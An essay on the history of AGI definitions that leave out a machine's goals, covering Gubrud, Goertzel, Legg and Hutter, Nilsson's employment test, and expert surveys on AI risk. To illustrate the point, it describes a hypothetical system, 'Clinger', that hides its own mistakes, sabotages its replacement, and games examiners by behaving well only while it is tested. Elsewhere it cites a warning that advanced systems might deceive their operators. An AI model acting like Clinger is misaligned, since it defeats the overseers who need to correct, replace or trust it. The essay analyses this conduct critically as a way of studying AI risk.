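# How AGI definitions that leave out goals shaped early debates about AI risk

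## What it means for a definition of AGI to leave out goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle a wide range of problems rather than one narrow task. In the 2000s and 2010s, a small community of computer scientists, philosophers and self-taught enthusiasts argued over whether anyone could build one and whether it would be dangerous. Most of them defined AGI by what the machine could do, and their definitions usually left out what goals, if any, it would have.

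Researchers who defined AGI without mentioning goals disagreed about safety. Some concluded that giving an AGI good goals was a separate problem that needed its own theory and researchers. Others expected engineers to deal with it while building the machine. The definitions may have contributed to this disagreement, and could have influenced people in either direction. Someone who defines intelligence without mentioning goals may never think to ask about them. Or the omission may make the danger plain, because a machine could meet the definition and have any goals at all.

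### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race between great powers. By AGI he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in practically any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could do things like run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle. The definition does not mention goals, and in Gubrud's main scenario the goals are those of governments. Much of his worry was about obedience. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, while a fully automated war machine would go into action without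 delay.

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who spread the term, did not know of this paper at the time. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it because no real system is ever completely general and "artificial" suggested a mere tool, and he had more than tools in mind. But he liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, and he used the title. The book came out in 2007 according to IBM, though Goertzel remembers 2005.

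The term "AGI" appealed to researchers who thought AI had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, according to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Joanna Bryson, who was working in the field at the time, took the term as an insult to everyone else. Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein ran a first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the first full AGI conference followed in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel said in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that the workshop showed him how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet to protect their reputations.

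He also insisted that the conferences stay neutral about method. Logicians, people who modelled human cognition and followers of the mathematician Ray Solomonoff all attended. This neutrality probably favoured capability-only definitions, which judge whether a system is intelligent by what it can achieve, regardless of its goals. People who disagree about how a mind works can still agree on a list of things it should be able to do.

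Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used an example in MIRI's *What is AGI?* to show what "general" excludes. If a team combined the best narrow programs of the day, the resulting "Kludge AI" would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. It would not count as AGI, because it could not necessarily take on a fairly arbitrary new problem or transfer what it learned in one domain to another.

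Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, the aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to think that matching such an AI's values to human ones would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) instead describes the original mission as building *safe* advanced AI. MIRI's account is less flattering to the institute, which is some reason to believe it. The institute took the name MIRI in January 2013, after selling its annual conference to Singularity University and agreeing to stop sharing a brand with it (MIRI, 2013).

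### Four places to put goals

Task tests define AGI without any reference to goals. They count a system as AGI if it completes a named task or set of jobs. In 2012, Goertzel and colleagues proposed the coffee test, in which a robot must enter an ordinary American house it has never seen and work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine, the coffee and the right buttons. The robot's reason for making coffee doesn't affect the result.

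Definitions that leave out goals are still common. In 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published a framework that scores AI models in ten cognitive domains (Fortune, 2026). None of the ten covers what a model is trying to do. Defenders of such definitions usually give a practical reason. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a survey of AGI definitions, cites a 2023 proposal by Google DeepMind researchers who chose "capabilities rather than processes" because outsiders can test what a system accomplishes but have little insight into how it works inside.

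Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that AGI definitions that leave out goals are less neutral than they look. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which involves a judgement about which work counts. The objection is fair, but it concerns the values of the people who write the definition, and a definition can reflect those values without including any for the machine.

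Another option is to have the goals come from outside. Whoever sets up the system or its environment decides what counts as success, and intelligence is how well the system does by that standard. In chess, for example, the rules determine what counts as winning, and a program is judged by how well it wins. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter applied this idea more generally in their universal intelligence measure, which scores an agent by the reward it collects over a huge range of environments. Much of AI engineering also works this way. Burden and colleagues note that reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, typically learn to maximise an expected reward, and that in the 2000s AI research at large moved towards modelling systems as rational agents that do the same. They also point out that human beings do not obviously work this way. This kind of definition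 does include a goal, but leaves someone else to specify it, and the measure doesn't cover whether they specify it well.

A definition can also refer to an agent's own goals without specifying what they are. Goertzel's favourite formula for general intelligence is "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources". The agent must have goals, but the formula doesn't specify which ones. Two machines that are equally good at planning, at biology and at getting people to cooperate are therefore equally intelligent under the formula, even if one is trying to eradicate malaria and the other is trying to spread it.

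The distinction between a goal assigned from outside and a machine's own goal is less clear than it sounds. Goertzel's phrase does not specify who chose the goals, and a machine could adopt an assigned objective so thoroughly that it becomes the machine's own. The distinction still matters for safety. It is natural to picture a person checking the results of an assigned goal and changing it, but if the goal is the machine's own, one has to ask how the machine would react to an attempt to change it.

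Last, a definition can treat forming goals as part of intelligence. A small child starts out wanting food, warmth and company. Some years later the same child wants to win at chess or become a vet. These new goals grow out of experience, along with the child's understanding of the world. On this kind of view, a machine that only ever pursued a fixed objective would lack part of intelligence, however well it performed. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and a central figure in the AGI community, is the view's best-known defender there. A designer who wanted a machine that forms its own goals to form good ones would have to choose the right starting objective and also think about how the machine's upbringing would shape later goals.

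This last type is a goal-centred definition, which includes the system's own goals or how it forms them. The coffee test, the reward measure and Goertzel's formula are all capability-only definitions, even though two of them involve goals.

### Final and instrumental goals

A distinction from the philosophy of action helps show what capability-only definitions leave out. A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. The robot in the kitchen opens the cabinet to find the coffee and finds the coffee to brew it, so opening the cabinet and finding the coffee are instrumental goals. Brewing may be the final goal, or it may be another instrumental one. One robot might make coffee because the householder asked for it and its only final goal is to do what people ask. Another might make coffee so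 that the householder will let it into the house again. Both robots would pass the test because they press the same buttons.

Tests of ability mostly measure instrumental skill, the ability to find means to an end. They can show a lot about how a machine gets from one step to the next, but very little about its final goal. This limitation is harmless for a coffee machine, but it could be harmful if a machine is so good at finding means that people can no longer correct it. People disagreed about whether AGI would be like that.

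### Two meanings of "a separate problem"

Hardly anyone in the 2000s called this problem *alignment*, which now means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want. People at the Singularity Institute used Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to have benevolent goals and keep them, while others spoke of AGI safety. By 2013 Muehlhauser was telling Goertzel that "Friendly AI" was a poor name for a research field, and Goertzel agreed that it would not catch on.

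In a discussion thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, suggested the replacement term, "alignment", in 2014. Drafts of the institute's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October of that year and used "aligned AI" by 20 November. Another participant asked Russell in person and reports that he denied coining the name. Both accounts can be right, since Russell could have recommended the word without inventing it. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter had already used "value alignment". The same discussion dates the word's real spread to 2018, when a newsletter and an online forum adopted it. A founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute remembers, in *Alignment and safety, part one*, that "AI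 safety" and "AI alignment" both came into use around 2015. Describing someone's view in 2005 as a view on alignment therefore means translating it into later vocabulary.

When people say that alignment is a separate problem from building AGI, they may be making either of two claims. *Logical separation* is the claim that a system's capability does not determine its goals. The best-known statement of this claim is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the idea is much older than that name. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine purely by its capability, as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that would be unnecessary if great intellect guaranteed docility.

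The other claim, the *separate research programme*, is that safe goals need their own research, before or apart from work on capability. MIRI set this out in a December 2014 agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which it introduced in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers fix their mistakes. They wanted a theory of why anyone should trust such a system, not just a system that seemed to work. They argued that researchers could start on the foundations immediately, years before AGI existed.

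Logical separation leads to this programme only if a theory of safety is possible without the machine, ordinary engineering is likely to fall short, and people cannot correct the errors afterwards, or at least not easily. None of these conditions follows from a definition of intelligence, so a person can accept logical separation without accepting the programme. One reader of the MIRI agenda came close to this position. In a comment under *MIRI’s technical research agenda*, he doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed. He argued that "safety and capability must co-evolve" and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. He still saw a need for safety work, so he was not assuming that clever machines would be good, but he rejected doing that work first and at a distance from the machines.

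### How to tell whether a definition mattered

Two kinds of evidence would show that a definition influenced an opinion and didn't just coincide with it. The first is an argument that uses the definition as a premise and would fail without it. Gubrud's argument comes close. His AGI by definition replaces human brains in military work, so it removes the tiredness and reluctance that hold back human armies, which leads to his runaway war machine. The second is a comparison between people who differ only in their definition and reach different conclusions.

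It is hard to isolate how a definition of AGI affected someone's views on risk, because people who defined AGI differently also tended to differ in how soon they expected it, how suddenly they thought it would improve, what they had built themselves and who paid them. Someone who was already worried may also have picked a definition that made the worry vivid. It therefore helps to look for people who shared a definition and still disagreed. Muehlhauser and Goertzel seem to be such a pair. In 2013 Muehlhauser explained general intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains and gave Goertzel's formula as an equivalent. That October he asked Goertzel, an adviser to the institute, for advice on founding a field of Friendly AI research. Goertzel replied that the institute might be framing the whole problem too narrowly.

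The Singularity Institute set out in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, but within about three years it was working mainly on how to make such AI safe. If its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky meant the same thing by "intelligence" throughout, his definition cannot explain why he changed his mind.

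## Task tests, from the Turing test to the employment test

In 2013 MIRI's staff often heard that AGI was too ill-defined for anyone to say much about it. Luke Muehlhauser replied with four tests that a machine might have to pass to count as AGI, listed in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty. All four test whether a machine can perform certain tasks and leave out its goals, although MIRI worried most about the goals a powerful machine would have.

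### What a machine has to do to pass

The oldest task test is the Turing test. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a person hold a written conversation and try to tell whether the other party is a human or a machine. People have interpreted this test in many ways, so Muehlhauser chose the version behind the Loebner Prize. Since 1990, Hugh Loebner had offered $100,000 to the first program to pass. The exact conditions would be set only after a program had won a smaller prize of $25,000, but MIRI expected that a program would have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation on any subject and also interpret sounds and pictures.

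The Turing test reveals little about what a machine wants. A judge can ask, but the machine passes by answering as a person would. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes an AGI researcher who thought that a machine would have to fake irrationality, imperfection and emotions to pass. Another remarked that human minds get bored and care about things like sexual attraction, which would probably get in the way of good science. So a machine without the usual human motives could do excellent research and still pass the Turing test by pretending to have them.

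The coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen, comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's 2007 prediction that nobody would ever build such a robot. Ben Goertzel's robot college student test, from 2012, requires a robot to enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as the other students and get its degree. The robot can't pass with only the skills it arrives with, because it has to learn new ones over several years.

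Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for Turing's. Programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the share of those jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson took his examples from an American job listing, and the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints some of them, including paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. The institute points out that another, housekeeping cleaner, covers Wozniak's coffee test. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and he asked them what they thought "human-level AI" meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

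Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose program for each, but his test doesn't require this. A company could in principle cover the whole list of jobs with enough narrow programs, and the result would be a larger version of the "Kludge AI" that Muehlhauser refused to call general.

Muehlhauser still preferred the employment test to the other three, and people who were trying to build AGI liked it too. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted Nilsson's goal when they drew up a roadmap for the field. They thought human intelligence was too varied for a fine-grained measure, and the best they could agree on was a practical high-level goal. Goertzel was one of the paper's twelve authors, so he and Muehlhauser disagreed about safety even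 though they accepted the same test and the same formula for intelligence.

Muehlhauser planned to replace the definition within twenty years, as AGI came closer. He had in mind some embarrassing predictions about chess. In 1958, Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect. As late as 1976, I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring ultraintelligence very near. Programs later beat every human player without becoming good at anything else. Google's self-driving cars also relied on what Muehlhauser called "cheats", such as detailed maps of nearly every road, which he might not have foreseen in the 1960s had he been writing then.

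In these cases the task required less general ability than people had assumed. A harder or broader task can fix that, and the employment test is an attempt at one, but it still leaves out the machine's goals.

### Two systems with the same marks

To make the employment test more exact, Muehlhauser suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and giving machines the vocational exam for each one. A machine tested on lorry driving, for example, would take the written and driving exams for an American commercial licence.

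Suppose two systems take these exams. Helper's final goal is to help its employer, and Clinger's is to stay employed at any cost. Both brake for pedestrians and keep to the speed limit in the driving exam, Helper because its employer wants the load delivered safely and Clinger because it would lose its job if it crashed. Both also find the right precedent in the paralegal exam and notice a duplicate invoice entry in the bookkeeping exam. Good driving and good bookkeeping are instrumental goals for both systems. The marks depend only on what a system does during the exam, so Helper and Clinger get the same marks in every subject and count as equally close to AGI.

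The difference shows up later, when the employer finds a cheaper system and asks the old one to train it. Helper does so, but Clinger teaches it badly, or has arranged the accounts over the years so that no other system can follow them. Clinger also has a reason to hide any old mistakes of its own that it finds in the books.

An examiner might try to test for goals by asking whether the candidate would train its own replacement. But Clinger can predict which answer the examiner wants, and would give it to keep the job. A practical trial with a real replacement would catch a clumsy Clinger, but one that could recognize the trial would behave well until it ended. A more capable Clinger does better on these extra tests, so they mostly measure its ability again.

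Exams for people also leave out goals, but this usually does little harm. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, warns that tests developed to tell human beings apart, or to judge whether a human candidate is fit for something, can mislead when the candidate is a machine. A driving examiner can assume that a human learner wants to avoid dying in a crash, but nobody can assume this of a machine.

The best defence of the employment test is that real jobs test character, at least a little. A security guard who robs the warehouse is not doing the job acceptably, and neither is a marriage counsellor who keeps couples unhappy so that they go on paying. An employer could therefore learn something about what a system wants by employing it for years, even if exams didn't reveal it. Nilsson gave up this advantage when he refined the test to require only that people have the capability to automate the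 jobs, not that machines actually take them over. He reasoned, sensibly, that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. But Clinger can do the jobs, so it would pass the refined test without anyone having to employ it and find out what it wants.

### Surveys that asked about outcomes separately

People who surveyed experts about the future of AI also tended to define it by tasks and to ask separately whether it would turn out well. The questions were already separate in the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would reach adult human intelligence and about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others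 called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, asked 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in 2009, most of them active AI researchers, when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human level. *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, gives the median answers for the Turing test as a 10% chance by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Some participants asked which version of the test the surveyors meant. The surveyors steered them towards an hour-long conversation because a chatbot might get through a five-minute one by trickery.

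The participants estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity in three cases, where the first AGI to pass the Turing test was built by an open-source project, by the American military or by a company seeking profit. Four of them put it above 60% in every case. Only four gave the same figure for all three. The machine passes the same test in each case, so most participants must have thought the outcome depended on something the test leaves out. They disagreed about what that was. Goertzel and colleagues report that several worried about the AGI itself, and others about people misusing it.

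Two years later James Barrat and Ben Goertzel asked people who had attended AGI-11 two questions. Sixty of the more than 200 registrants replied. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and about 85% thought it would benefit humankind. People who attend a conference on building AGI are probably more hopeful than most about building it soon, and perhaps also about what would happen afterwards.

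Alexander Kruel, who wrote for the online forum LessWrong, sought opinions from beyond the AGI conferences. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that he interviewed 37 experts from 2011, probably until 2012. His first question usually asked when AI would roughly match or surpass people at programming, engineering, mathematics and science, even if it was better at some of these than at others. Twenty people gave full numerical answers, with medians of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance.

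He then asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", by which he meant an AGI that can modify itself and is not provably non-dangerous. The wording assumes logical separation, since an AGI with the same ability could be done badly or well. Pat Hayes answered zero and called the whole idea ludicrous. Peter Gacs put the probability near 1%. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought that survival would then depend on whether "our robot masters" decided to keep some people around. AI Impacts concluded that most interviewees seemed to find extinction implausible.

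Nilsson was among them. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he replaced Kruel's "human-level" with his own employment test and gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do about 80% of human jobs by 2050. He thought it 90% likely that such a system could then improve itself to a massively superhuman level within five years, again as measured by jobs. Yet he put the chance of extinction from badly done AI at 0.01% for the century. When Kruel asked whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI, Nilsson replied that this work should go on alongside work on AGI, with a little more money immediately and vastly more as AGI got closer.

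A reader of the interview found the 90% and the 0.01% hard to reconcile. Another defended Nilsson by appealing to his definition, arguing that doing 80% of jobs is much less than general intelligence, and that researchers who set out to automate production are less likely to create something that wipes people out. In this reader's example, a machine at an office-supplies company would want to fill orders for paperclips, not to maximise the number in existence. This is one of the few clear cases of someone using a task definition as a premise in an argument about risk. The argument fails because it infers the machine's goal from its job. The employment test requires only that the machine can fill the orders, which Clinger could also do. One forum comment is also weak evidence that task definitions reassured people in general.

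Another interviewee, Peter Bentley of University College London, came close to denying logical separation. He thought that computers with any intelligence at all would be "very friendly", because humans are so good at killing that it would be stupid to get in their way. This gives a machine a reason to act friendly whatever its final goal is, but only while people remain more dangerous than machines. Clinger behaves well for a similar reason.

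Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, inviting 549 people in four groups and getting 170 replies. They wanted a definition based on what a machine can do, and they avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because people associated these with particular camps. They chose "high-level machine intelligence", which "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is close to Nilsson's test. They asked respondents when it would exist, then told them to assume that it would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives each group's median year for a 50% chance of arrival and its average probability for each outcome.

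| Group | Replies | 50% chance by | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
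| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

All four groups read the same definition, but AGI conference attendees gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did, so something other than the wording must explain the gap. Earlier dates might explain part of it, since the AGI group expected high-level machine intelligence ten years sooner. But the philosophy conference attendees expected it at about the same time as the two more technical groups and still gave catastrophe more than twice the probability. Selection probably matters too. The AGI and philosophy groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and they replied at much higher rates. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's coming book on superintelligence, which may have attracted people who already took the subject seriously.

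In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) tightened Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence to require that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In May and June 2016 they surveyed researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 they contacted responded. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. The survey instead asked some respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, which should be nearly equivalent, but their forecast reached 50% only after 122 years. The wording of a task definition can evidently shift forecasts of AGI by decades.

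Respondents also gave probabilities for the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad, and 5% for extremely bad, such as human extinction. These researchers were more optimistic than the people at the AGI conferences.

Grace and colleagues then referred respondents to Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous if its goals do not match human ones. About 70% thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem. Only about 8%, however, thought working on it right away was more valuable than working on other problems in the field, while 28% thought it as valuable and 63% thought it less valuable. Only a third expected it to be harder than those other problems. When asked about research on minimising the risks of AI in general, 48% wanted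 society to give it more priority and only 12% wanted less. Respondents disagreed about how valuable it was to work on the problem of goals right away, but not because they defined AGI differently, since the survey asked them all about the same kind of machine.

The surveys asked about arrival and outcome separately, so their designers evidently thought that a machine could meet the definition and still turn out well or badly. If AGI had been benevolent by definition, the question about outcome would have been pointless. It is less clear what the respondents had in mind, because the five-point scale does not distinguish a bad outcome caused by a machine with bad goals from one caused by mass unemployment or by a government with an automated army. The questions may also have been separated partly for convenience. Müller and Bostrom wanted a few questions with simple choices so that busy people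 would reply, and asking about each topic separately is the obvious way to do that.

These surveys also can't show whether a definition without goals changes how worried people are. To test that, a surveyor would have to give half the respondents a task definition and the other half a definition that mentions the machine's goals, then ask everyone about outcomes. Grace and colleagues varied the definition when they asked about dates, but they asked about the long-run effect of only one kind of machine. Later surveys in the same series varied the question about extreme risk, for example by adding a time limit of a hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median was 5% or 10% for all three versions in 2023. This is some evidence that the wording of the outcome question doesn't affect the answers much, but it doesn't show whether changing the definition would.

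### Later definitions by task and ability

In OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. This is recognisably a descendant of the employment test, but Nilsson wanted machines that do jobs acceptably, and OpenAI raised the bar to doing them better than people. The charter also requires the systems to be highly autonomous, which excludes a machine that could do all the work but only acts when someone tells it to. A machine's goals matter more when it acts independently, but the definition still leaves them out, because a highly autonomous system could pursue any goal.

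*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal, again left autonomy out of the definition and rated it on a separate scale. The paper rates a system by how many kinds of mental task it can do and how well it does them compared with skilled adults. "Competent AGI" is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most of these tasks, "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile, and "artificial superintelligence", the top level, outperforms everyone. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at "Emerging AGI", one level below Competent. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier, was a co-author.

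A second scale describes how people use the system. It runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but Morris and colleagues stress that people still choose among them. Someone could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant. They list misalignment and concentration of power among the risks at the top of this scale. They also expect that machines at the two highest levels of the first scale might deceive their operators to achieve a badly specified goal.

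Morris and colleagues leave goals out of their definition of AGI but include them in their account of autonomy. They write that their top level of autonomy implicitly describes an AI that can "act in an aligned fashion" without constant oversight and knows when to consult people. Yet they list misalignment as one of the risks at that level. Perhaps they mean that a system should get full autonomy only if it is aligned, and that the risk comes from giving it to one that isn't. In that case someone has to find out whether a system is aligned before giving it full autonomy, and its AGI rating won't help. They do want AGI tests to cover some abilities useful for safety, such as knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people think. But Clinger could have both abilities and use them to work out when it can safely avoid asking.

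"A Definition of AGI", which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, returns to defining AGI by ability alone, which it scores in ten cognitive domains. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety is known for a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Like Muehlhauser twelve years earlier, Hendrycks was very worried about AI and chose a definition that leaves out a machine's goals.

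### The case for tests without goals

People who worry about an AI's goals have a clear reason to leave goals out of the definition of AGI. If AGI had to have good goals, a machine that could do every job but had terrible goals would not count, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive would not cover that machine. Someone who wants a warning of dangerous ability needs a test that such a machine would pass.

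A test is also useful only if people can carry it out. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) judges tests by whether they help AI researchers make progress. Adams and colleagues thought the greatest non-technical obstacle to AGI was the lack of a common framework for comparing results. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition because scientists have no agreed way to detect it. Final goals are similarly hard to test for, since an examiner has to infer them from what the machine does.

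Borhane Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors don't accept that measurability settles the matter. Their survey of AGI definitions lists choices that they think people mistake for technical ones. One is whether an AGI needs a body. The coffee test requires one, as do many of Nilsson's jobs, while Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call that decision unexplained, which is a little harsh, since Morris and colleagues do say that physical skills make a system more general without being a prerequisite for AGI. But leaving out physical tasks does favour office work over jobs such as roofing. Another choice is whether to compare a machine with one person or with a group. A firm or a scientific community can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, and most tests don't account for this.

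The choice that matters most for alignment is what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the "instrumentality thesis", the usual view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent happens to have. They point out that intelligence could instead include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. If an employer tells a machine to write letters that will frighten pensioners out of their savings, a task test gives the machine credit for writing convincing ones. On the alternative view, the machine would be less intelligent if it never asked whether the letters were worth writing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the usual view leads engineers to build machines that pursue their designers' goals and cannot question them. They ask whether people want completely subservient machines or machines that can help decide what to aim for.

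Defining AGI by a task test means choosing, without discussion, a machine that pursues the goals it is given over one that can reject them. The second kind may not be safer. A machine that can reject the goal of robbing pensioners can also reject the goal of letting its operators switch it off, and it will judge both by values that it got from somewhere. To make such a machine safe, its designers would have to know what makes its judgement about goals good, and that is at least as hard to test as whether it has the goals they gave it.

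Their point about measurement is harder to answer. Drawing on sociologists who study how standards spread, they argue that people who organise work and money around a measure begin to take it for granted, and that the measure then starts to shape what it measures. Something similar could easily happen with AGI. A laboratory that scores its systems on jobs or cognitive domains has a number to raise, and investors and newspapers can follow it. Without a comparable number for goals, work on goals may look like a distraction from progress, even to people who accept that it matters and don't assume that capable machines will be good.

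Morris and colleagues say their rule against looking inside the machine may not last, because progress in understanding how AI systems work inside might bring internal processes into future definitions. If researchers learned to read a system's final goals reliably, an examiner could tell Helper from Clinger before either started work.

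## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

Task tests use tasks from human life, so they suit machines that work roughly as people do. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and his doctoral adviser Marcus Hutter, proposes a definition meant to apply equally well to a dog, a fly or a machine with senses unlike any animal's. It defines intelligence with a single equation that refers to no job, language or human skill. Unlike the employment test, the equation gives the machine a goal, but the machine's environment determines what that goal is.

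### From psychology to an equation

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, stressed good sense and adapting to circumstances, and others stressed learning from experience. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life", which could mean good grades for one person and a basketball career for another. Legg and Hutter noticed that these definitions all describe an individual who succeeds at something in surroundings they don't fully know. They summarized this as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

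An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. To express their definition mathematically, Legg and Hutter had to decide how an agent learns its goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. Explaining the goal in words would exclude agents that don't understand language, such as dogs. They therefore used rewards, as animal trainers do. In their model, the environment sends the agent a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good its current situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

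The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and this repeats indefinitely. Mathematically, the agent (written π) is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, based on everything that has happened so far. The environment (μ) is a similar rule for observations and rewards. The agent could be a computer program or a person pressing buttons, because the rule describes only the agent's actions, not its internal workings.

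The next step is to score an agent in one environment. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first has 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 turns they have 900 and 936. Which agent is better depends on how much late rewards count. Researchers usually shrink future rewards at a fixed rate, but Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to depend on which rate somebody picked. They allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment determines how much late rewards are worth. The agent's value in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there.

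General intelligence means doing well in many environments, so Legg and Hutter included every environment that a computer program could describe, even those that involve chance. Because there are infinitely many of these, they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so people already score higher on these tests by preferring simple explanations.

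To measure simplicity, they used *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high one. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so the weight is 2 to the power of −K. An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is its value in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight, added up over the whole set of environments, E:

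$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

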